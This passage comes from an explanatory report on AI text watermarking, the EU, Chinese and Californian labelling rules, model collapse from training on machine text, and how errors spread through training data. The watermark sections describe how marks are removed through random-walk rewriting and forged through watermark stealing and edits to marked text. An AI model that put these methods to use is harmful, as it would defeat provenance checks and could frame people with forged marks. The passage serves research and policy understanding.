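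Adding marked passages to a person's own writing damages the mark less than paraphrasing or translation does, and a detector can still find the mark if enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens the mark substantially, and according to Nemecek and colleagues, translation removes it. But a translation by Claude carries a full mark, because Claude chose every word of it. A detector could therefore flag Claude's English translation of a Polish novelist's book and miss an essay that Claude wrote and another program translated.

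Measurements show that removing Anthropic's watermark takes more than changing a few words, but that a complete rewrite is enough, as Anthropic acknowledges. They do not support critics' complaint that the mark is impossible to escape. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a GitHub tool that supposedly removed the watermark had collected more than 10,000 stars, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

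### What a detector's verdict is worth

As with screening for altered commands, a 1% false-alarm rate matters more when marked text is rare. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens with a detector that finds 80% of marked ones. If 100 essays are marked, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 9, so about 90% of its accusations are right. If only 10 are marked, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the accused students are innocent. OpenAI raised the same concern in 2024 when explaining why it had not released a text watermark it had built.

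Even a correct detection may not tell a university whether a student wrote an essay. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, so a student who wrote an essay and had Claude rework the English could be flagged along with one who had Claude write all of it. Light proofreading changes so few words that it may leave no detectable mark. Researchers have published few error rates for texts that combine human and machine writing. Google's released detector can return "uncertain" as a third result.

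The absence of a mark proves even less. The text may be too short for a detector to find the mark, or somebody may have rewritten it. It may also come from another company's model, which uses a different key, or from an open model on a private computer, where the user can leave the watermark out.

People often confuse watermark detectors with programs such as Pangram, which look for typical features of machine writing and need no key. Researchers found that detectors of this kind wrongly flag people who write in English as a second language more often than native speakers, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. Nemecek and colleagues note that this finding does not directly apply to watermarks, which depend on a key rather than style. But their survey of the evidence also found that watermarks are easier to detect in some languages than in others.

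A watermark can convey more than whether a machine wrote the text. Some designs encode a short message, such as the model version or an account number, and a company could also give each customer a different key. Anthropic states that its watermark identifies no user, organisation or conversation. The published SynthID-Text method encodes nothing about the user, but an outsider could not tell if a company gave customers separate keys. Confirming Anthropic's statement would therefore require an independent auditor to examine how it manages its keys.

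### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

In "Watermarks in the Sand" (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues called a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. They proved that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark exists. Better engineering might still make watermarks harder to remove.

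"Watermarks in the Sand" assumes that an attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes that fairly often keep it good. It also assumes that a series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other. An attacker who keeps making changes and rejects the harmful ones will eventually reach what is in effect a random choice among all good answers, independent of the original. A detector that rarely gives false alarms can flag only a small share of all good answers, so it will probably not flag this one. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. In the paper's experiments, the attack removed three published text watermarks with only minor losses of quality.

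The assumptions are open to challenge. Some prompts have few good answers, or good answers so different that small changes can't lead from one to another without passing through bad ones. An attacker judging the text's quality may miss a subtle error in a legal clause, so the final text could be worse than it looks. The process also takes many steps, and a student in a hurry will not bother. The theorem leaves room for weaker watermarks that catch people who don't try to hide what they did. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues could reply that better models make both judging and rewriting easier, so their assumptions become more realistic each year. But an attacker with a model good enough to rewrite the text well could often have used it to write the original, with no watermark to remove.

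Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the theorem rules out an inescapable watermark but does not show that removal is easy. A watermark can therefore help identify machine text when people are not trying to hide its origin, but a missing mark is not evidence of human authorship when someone is determined to deceive.

### Forged marks

A forger adds a model's mark to text that the model never wrote. This creates false evidence against someone, whereas removing a mark leaves a text without evidence of its origin. A forger could publish bomb threats or libel that a detector would attribute to Claude, or make a person's own essay look like ChatGPT's.

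Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in "Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models" (2024) that an attacker can learn enough from marked answers alone to forge several green-list watermarks. The attack cost less than $50 and worked more than 80% of the time on average, and the same knowledge helped with removing the marks. Keeping the key secret is therefore not always enough to protect a watermark. However, the attack was tested on research designs, so it does not show that anyone can forge the marks now in Claude or ChatGPT.

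Design choices that help a watermark survive editing can also make it easier to forge. If the green list depends on only one previous token, or never changes, replacing a word with a synonym affects fewer token scores. But the pattern also repeats more often, so an observer can learn it from fewer examples. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can create. Companies have not adopted these for their chatbots.

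A forger may be able to edit text that already carries the mark instead of imitating it. Suppose a model writes 400 tokens of advice about a medicine, and somebody changes the dose from 5 to 50 milligrams. Nearly every other token is untouched, so the detector still attributes the text to the model, even though it now contains a dangerous error. Qi Pang, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues described attacks of this kind in "No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking" (2024).

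No single mark can both survive an edit and reveal it, because a mark that survives gives the same result before and after. A digital signature stops verifying after any change, so it would expose an altered drug dose but would also fail if someone only corrected a comma. A publisher who wants readers to find the source of edited copies therefore needs a watermark, while a nurse who has to know that nobody changed the dose needs a signature.

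### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to providers, the companies that offer AI systems, and to deployers, the organisations that use them professionally. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission says their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Hamit (2026) adds in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that companies need not label material they produced before August.

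The law does not name a technique. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 and later judged adequate. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while others must prove to national authorities that their own methods are good enough. The code marks content in two layers, with signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, lists a third, optional measure, keeping fingerprints or logs of generated content in a database. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Tech Policy Press points out that the code uses layers because no single method satisfies all four legal requirements.

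The requirements for text are fairly loose. The code does not require a watermark in free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal. This makes technical sense because detectors often miss shorter passages, but it exempts many chatbot answers and most commands. The law also sets no minimum detection rate, and Desmarais reports that it is uncertain whether textGrain will satisfy the law. The European Commission's press release on its guidelines lists spelling and grammar correction among the exceptions for standard editing.

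Deployers, by contrast, must visibly label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A quick check of spelling and formatting does not count as review. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, warns that the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after the reviewer has approved it.

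The law agrees here with people who put responsibility first, since it accepts an accountable editor in place of a label. But the exception covers only the visible label. The provider's watermark remains, so a newspaper could lawfully publish a reviewed article without a label and a detector could still flag it as machine text. The flag would be correct, but readers might take it as proof that the newspaper had hidden something.

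National authorities enforce most of these rules, together with the EU's AI Office. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What companies had done by December 2026

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, 103 of them the section for providers. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those 103. Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI are not on its list but are free to comply in other ways. A signature does not show what text a company marks. Three signatories have described their systems in some detail.

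| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide | Anthropic promised a detection service in August |
| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024 | Google has published the method and code, but outsiders cannot test the live system |
| OpenAI | Qualifying text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and from some models elsewhere if the developer asks for it | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

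Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. On the day the transition period ended, Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* reported that Anthropic was still preparing the watermark for its older models. Clubic also cited Le Monde's report that OpenAI had switched on textGrain in ChatGPT in November. OpenAI presents its limited launch as a way to learn from real use, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. An answer ChatGPT writes for someone in Chicago normally carries no mark, even if it ends up on a website that Europeans read.

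The computer scientist Scott Aaronson started this family of watermarks with a 2022 proposal and worked on the problem at OpenAI. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. OpenAI restricts access to its text detector because the detector can miss marks and raise false alarms. An open detector would also let an attacker test altered versions of a text until one escaped detection.

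Watermarks also become harder to check as the number of detectors grows. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that host the same open model, each with its own key. A reader who wanted to check one post would have to ask all hundred. Even if a single website could query them all at once, the false alarms would add up. If each company's detector had a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would wrongly flag a human-written post would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring the total back to 1%, each company would have to lower its false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000, and its detector would then miss more of the marked text.

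### China and California

China's labelling rules came into force earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it, a duty the EU's Article 50 does not impose. The rules also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. A user can ask for output without a visible label, and the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. For copied text, the Chinese system depends on the visible label, which anyone willing to break the rule can easily delete.

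The United States has no federal law that requires watermarks, although CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, notes that several states have acted. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers generated images, video and audio but not text, applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It requires them to embed marks in what they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool, which European users of text models still lack. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, and it now takes effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

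## Does training on machine-written text degrade later models?

Most machine-written text on the web carries no mark that developers could use to filter it out, so some of it enters the training data of later models. If each model learns only from the output of the one before, quality falls with each generation. The damage stays limited when developers keep their older human text and add new text to it, and some kinds of synthetic data speed up training. OpenAI's figures for its own models show faster progress since early 2026, which is good evidence against a general decline today but little evidence on whether models are losing rare facts.

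Researchers who fear model collapse and those who find the fear exaggerated mostly accept each other's mathematics. They disagree about which assumptions fit the real web and what should count as "collapse".

### How a closed loop loses variety

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known warning about this kind of training. It describes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, and late collapse, in which the model produces a narrow range of output that barely resembles the original data.

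They trace this to errors that build up because each generation learns the previous one's mistakes and adds its own. The most important is sampling error, which occurs because any finite data set leaves some things out by chance. A model can also have the wrong form for its data. A single bell curve, for example, can't fit data with two humps, however many examples there are. Finally, the training procedure may miss the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

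Sampling error alone can destroy information. Suppose a fact appears on a few pages of a huge collection. A model learns from the collection and writes a new one of the same size, mentioning each fact about as often as it appeared in the original. By chance, the rare fact may appear on more or fewer pages than before. If it appears on none, the next model never learns it, and the fact is permanently lost.

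| Pages with the fact at the start | Chance of loss after one generation | Chance of loss after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Less than one in ten million |

Shumailov and colleagues show that when each model is trained only on the previous model's output, the loop always ends with one item repeated forever if it runs long enough. A common item is more likely than a rare one to be the one that remains.

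The same thing happens to measurements. Suppose a model learns adult heights by fitting a bell curve to n people. It then generates n new heights, and the next model fits its curve to those alone. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, a measure of how widely the heights spread, is

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The formula measures each height from the sample's own mean x̄. Any sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly low. On average it is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance σ². The next model starts from this smaller variance and shrinks it again, so after g generations the expected variance is

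(1 − 1/n)^g σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after a hundred generations. If the heights started with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it is now about 6. The mean has also drifted, typically by about 8 centimetres, because each generation keeps the last one's error and adds a new one.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias but does not prevent the collapse. The average variance across many such chains stays at its original value because a few chains with very large variance offset the many whose variance shrinks. A typical chain still keeps only about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, even with this correction, the variance falls to zero with certainty while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

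The shrinkage takes roughly n generations to become serious, so it is negligible for common patterns in billions of web pages. For a fact that appears on only three pages, n is three, so the shrinkage becomes serious after roughly three generations.

### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens following each block. This produced a data set as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated this until they had nine generations of models trained on generated text.

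The researchers scored each generation of the model on real Wikipedia text by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the rise was minor. The models made five passes through the data in the first test and ten in the second, so the 10% may not account for the whole difference.

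Given one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. To test whether repeated phrases had caused the decline, the researchers penalised repetition, and the perplexity roughly doubled.

Part of the loss may come from the researchers' use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, and so favours common wording in every generation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain that such settings remove rare text from the next training set. However, the researchers also built each new generation on the best-performing model, which they say may have made the collapse look milder than it would be in practice.

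### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Developers do not usually discard their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, note that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They therefore tested both replacing old data with model output and adding the output to the old data, first in small generative models and then in linear regression, where they could calculate the outcome exactly.

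A linear model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of d input numbers. The real outcomes follow the true weights w* plus random noise with variance σ². The first model fits its weights to T real examples. Its predictions for the same inputs, plus fresh noise, form the next model's training batch. Fitting a model to batch i recovers the weights that generated the batch, plus an error eᵢ from that batch's noise.

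If each batch replaces the one before, the errors pile up:

ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors introduced in each generation are independent, so their expected squares add. After n generations, the model's expected squared error is nσ²d/(T − d − 1), which is n times that of the first model.

If the batches accumulate, model n fits all n of them together, which amounts to averaging the separate fits. The first n − 1 batches give the previous weights, ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The average is

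ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Each batch's error is therefore divided by the batch's number, and its square by the square of that number. In units of the first model's error, the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in which synthetic data replace everything older but grow in amount, so that generation n has n batches, all from the latest model. The error then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is slow but has no limit.

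| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result from linear regression to a wider class of statistical models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set. They then trained the next model on either the new stories alone or the old and new stories together. Prediction error rose in every model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories the experiment started with, so the results show that keeping the starting data keeps later models stable even when that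 data is machine-written.

A model that generated faces did less well, and its error rose even with accumulated data, although much more slowly than with replacement. It still produced the main variations, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate smaller details such as glasses and other accessories. A model can therefore lose less common features while its average error stays limited.

### When limited error is still a loss

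After ten generations of accumulation, the regression model has 1.55 units of error. If the nine extra batches had been real, it would have had about 0.1. The synthetic batches left it worse than the first model, which learned from only one batch. Anyone who could have collected more human data instead would count this as serious damage.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove for regression that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They add that collapse is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ greatly from the real data.

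A simpler case shows why a small share can matter. Suppose a model estimates an average from N measurements with variance σ², and a share p of them comes from a source that is always wrong by an amount b. The expected squared error is about

σ²/N + p²b²

Adding data reduces only the first term. If σ and b are both 1 and the bad source supplies 1% of the data, the second term is 0.0001. With a million measurements, the mixture has about a hundred times the error of clean data. This counts as collapse by the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues, because more data would barely reduce the error, but not by the standard of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the error never rises as data are added.

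*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, found eight definitions of collapse in the research literature, most of which *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with real data counts as collapse. Others require a catastrophic increase, a change in how performance improves with more data, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of output unlike anything in the original data. A paper that rules out one kind of collapse may not rule out the others. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, argues that the share of real data on the future internet is central to the debate, but that collapse is not inevitable even if that share falls towards zero.

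The result of Dohmatob and colleagues depends on a synthetic source whose error does not shrink. That describes old chatbot answers that stay on the web for years, but it fits a developer's own synthetic data less well, because a better model will usually produce better training text for the next one.

### New human text among the machine text

A later web crawl collects new human writing as well as machine text, usually with no labels to tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this case for bell curves. Each round adds a batch of new data to all the earlier data. Some of the batch is real and the rest comes from the current model, and training treats all of it alike.

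Let r be the share of real data in the batch from round t, and v the batch's share of all the data collected so far. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the model converges to the true distribution exactly when the sum of rv over all rounds is infinite. With batches of equal size, v is roughly 1/t, so any constant, nonzero r is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An r that falls towards zero as slowly as 1/ln t is also enough. If r falls as fast as 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

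However, the model may converge extremely slowly. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls at the same rate as with real data, so halving it takes about twice as much data. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. With high synthetic shares, the error also rises before it falls, and in one simulation with 90% synthetic data it rose by 25%.

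These results undercut the claim, which Xie and Hu repeat, that collapse is generally irreversible. It is irreversible in a closed loop, but new real data can repair the damage. The results also give developers a reason to want marks of origin. In simulations with a million samples, of which 90 to 95% were synthetic, the unlabelled mixture was only about as useful as a thousandth of the real samples it contained. A perfect detector would have recovered the rest of their usefulness. McGraw's suspicion of web collections made after 2021 therefore has some support, but discarding them all would also remove the new human text that keeps the error falling.

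The theory assumes that the data follow a bell curve, so the only errors come from sampling. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They find that under standard conditions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. But they also construct examples, which they call artificial, in which a method that works well on real data collapses arbitrarily quickly on synthetic data, even though the old data are kept.

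A constant supply of real data also isn't enough if every generation adds the same distortion. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied models that generate images by removing noise step by step. These models normally stop just before the noise is gone because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a slight blur. They found that if the developer discards older data, even a perfect learner that gets new real data in every round settles on a permanently blurred version of the original, with fine structure weakened much more than broad structure. They also proved that the build-up of blur disappears if the developer moves the stopping point steadily closer to zero noise. Most language models don't generate text this way, so they don't have this particular flaw, but a repeated bias in their wording or choice of topics could have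 a similar effect.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Few of these experiments resemble the training of a commercial language model. Feiyang Kang and colleagues came closer in "Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training" (2025), which studies pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They trained more than 1,000 language models to compare ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rephrased and with textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch.

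Kang and colleagues found that, when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. Training only on textbook-style text gave clearly higher error on many kinds of writing, and mixtures that contained it showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on collapse mixed, and they tested only one generation, so errors had no chance to build up.

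The difference between the two kinds of synthetic text makes sense. A model that rephrases a web page gets its facts from the page, so a rare fact can survive if the rewriting is accurate. A model that writes a textbook without a source can include only what it learned in training, and its output tends to favor facts that appeared there often.

Companies have reported similar results. DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, reported in "BeyondWeb" (2025) that its rewritten web data trained models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data. The Chinese company Moonshot tested rewriting on an early version of its model Kimi K2. The model answered about 29% of short factual questions correctly after training once on each of ten rewritten versions of the source texts, compared with about 24% after training ten times on the originals. However, in its technical report on Phi-4 (2024), a model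 whose training data were about 40% synthetic, Microsoft wrote that test models trained only on synthetic data did worse on knowledge-heavy questions and invented more facts.

Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. In "Beyond Model Collapse" (2025), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues note that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. They trained models on generated solutions to a matrix problem and on generated news summaries. Using all the generated data led to collapse on both tasks. Selecting the better examples prevented it, even when the verifier choosing them was imperfect.

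Suppose a model answers 60% of its practice questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 570 correct and 40 wrong ones, so about 93% of the selected data are correct. The verifier adds information that the model lacked, so the training loop is no longer closed. This method particularly suits mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can serve as the verifier.

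A verifier can also hasten the loss of rare facts. Suppose it accepts 90% of true statements on familiar subjects but only 30% on obscure ones, because it can't confirm them. The obscure statements' share of the data then falls by about two-thirds each round, leaving about one twenty-seventh of the original share after three rounds. In "Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification" (2025), Bingji Yi and colleagues found a related limit in regression. Checked data can improve a model at first, but over many rounds the model converges on what the verifier treats as correct, including its mistakes.

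### Faster progress at OpenAI since early 2026

If machine text were already causing a general collapse, new models should be getting worse at predicting text, or at least have stopped improving. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict code from OpenAI's own software, which the company kept out of the training data. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to converse or reason.

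GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A third model, which began producing major mathematical results in 2026, scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model.

Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated the rate of improvement by fitting two straight lines to log-perplexity scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

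The reasons for the acceleration are in dispute. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and computing power, and to a lesser extent the automation of research. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problems and applied two years of delayed research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

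None of these explanations supports the case for general collapse. The models after GPT-5.2 improved quickly, even though people had by then put several more years of machine text online. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and someone could blame machine text for that slowdown. But if pollution did cause it, OpenAI has since found ways to overcome it, perhaps by filtering its data or choosing better sources.

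The curve cannot show whether machine text does harm, because better methods and more computing power may outweigh any damage. Measuring the harm would require training the same model twice, once on the data OpenAI used and once on an equal amount of clean human text. Every new model could therefore set a record and still show collapse as Dohmatob and colleagues define it, which is performing worse than it would have with real data.

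OpenAI's choice of test also limits the conclusion. Code is more regular than most prose and contains few facts about history or medicine. If a model wrote some of the test code, later models might predict it well partly because machine text is predictable, as Shumailov and colleagues saw with OPT-125m. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

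### Why rare facts could still disappear

When a model forgets rare facts, its average log-perplexity over many tokens barely changes. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of a general test depends on rare facts, and that forgetting them raises the model's log-perplexity on each of those tokens by 5 nats. This is a severe failure, because the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 150, but the average log-perplexity rises by only 0.0005. If models improved on general text as fast as they have on OpenAI's code test since February 2026, a little more than a day of progress would offset that rise.

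Even counting the examples of a rare category can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image models on pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. In each round, they mixed new real pictures with pictures from the previous model, some of which they deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, while other images had crossed the classifier's boundary into the bag category and kept the total up. Similarly, a language model might write about rare diseases as often as before but include fewer accurate details.

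This evidence comes from images and very small training sets. Current language models are also trained on far more text than OPT-125m was, and Moonshot's result suggests that rewriting real sources can help a model retain facts. Models' knowledge of rare facts may therefore be improving along with everything else. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a common painkiller has little reason to worry about model collapse, but neither the theory nor OpenAI's curve shows whether the same is true for a drug that only a handful of pages describe.

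To test directly whether machine-written text crowds out rare knowledge, researchers could collect facts from pages written before 2022, group them by the number of pages that mention each one, and question models that have no access to a search engine. Larger models remember more, so the test should compare models of the same size, some trained on recent web text and some not. If machine-written text has this effect, the models trained on recent text should do worse than the others on facts mentioned on three pages and about equally well on facts mentioned on a thousand.

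## Do particular errors return through training data, and can they be traced?

A good average score can hide a false statement that a model repeats more often, just as it can hide the loss of rare facts. A new model may answer more medical questions correctly than the old one but give the same wrong maximum dose for one rare drug nine times in ten, up from one time in ten with the old model. Only someone who asks about that drug will notice the error.

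Researchers have traced one nonsense phrase from badly scanned pages into several companies' models, although they had to infer part of its route. Nobody appears to have documented the full path of a falsehood that one model invented, people spread online, and a later model learned. Tracing such an error is feasible when the training data is public, but commercial models' training data rarely is.

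### How an error travels

In recursive pollution, someone publishes a model's false statement, such as a wrong dose, and a later model learns it. Before the later model is trained, other people may cite or copy the statement, often without knowing that a model wrote it, and a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) collects some of the copies. The later model can then give the wrong dose to someone who publishes it again.

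People carry out several of these steps. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that machine-written wording can circulate among people and institutions even if nobody retrains a model, and that whatever survives ends up in later collections. They cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Once a person has restated the wrong dose in their own words, nothing in the text shows that the error came from a machine.

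Most errors probably die out, for the same reason that rare facts do. Let R be the average number of pages in the next collection that result from one page with the error in the current collection, counting the page itself if it stays online. If R is below 1, the error eventually disappears. If R is above 1, it may still disappear by chance. When the number of copies varies as it did in the earlier example of rare facts, the probability q that an error on a single page eventually disappears satisfies

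q = e^(R(q − 1))

With R = 1.2, an error that starts on one page has about a 69% chance of disappearing (q ≈ 0.69). If it starts on ten pages, the chance is only about 2% (0.69¹⁰). An error's survival therefore depends heavily on early copying and on how many correct pages would lead a writer to doubt it. A false statement about an obscure drug may face few such pages.

A chatbot with a search engine can repeat a false claim from a web page without being trained on it. It may do so within hours of the page's publication, and it will stop if the page disappears from the search results. Asking the same model with search turned off helps to distinguish this from an error it has learned. Deliberate poisoning differs from accidental error because an attacker chooses the falsehood, can publish hundreds of pages at once, can word them to get past filters, and may try to reintroduce the falsehood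 after a developer removes it.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in scientific papers, but no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two 1950s papers in the journal Bacteriological Reviews. Digitisation software read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

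The phrase turned up again in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues think a separate mistake put it there, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist, writing under a pseudonym, pointed out the phrase in a Springer Nature paper in November 2022. The publisher retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its own journals as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". According to Snoswell and colleagues, Elsevier later issued a correction.

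Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently wrote the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. Witzenberger said in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that the difference between the older models and GPT-3 shows roughly when the phrase entered the training data.

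The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The dates are consistent with this. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtered Common Crawl pages from 2016 to 2019 made up 60% of GPT-3's training data, while BERT learned from books and Wikipedia. But GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so its size may explain part of the difference. The prompts came from the papers where the phrase began, so the test shows that the models had stored the phrase but not how often an ordinary user would see it.

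GPT-3 was trained on web pages from before chatbots were common, so it probably learned the phrase from scanning and translation errors rather than from another model. Models may then have put it into new papers, but this is uncertain. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who found several of the papers, suggested to Retraction Watch that a model had picked up the phrase and that a network of fraudulent authors had copied the model's text. The number of papers containing the phrase grew in the 2020s, which fits his theory, but repeated translation errors and ordinary plagiarism could also explain the growth.

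A developer who knows about a phrase can filter it out or train a model to reject it, so Snoswell and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that the error may now be permanent. However, they point out that a keyword filter would also delete articles that explain the mistake. Those articles could teach a model that the phrase is nonsense.

### An invented disease and invented references

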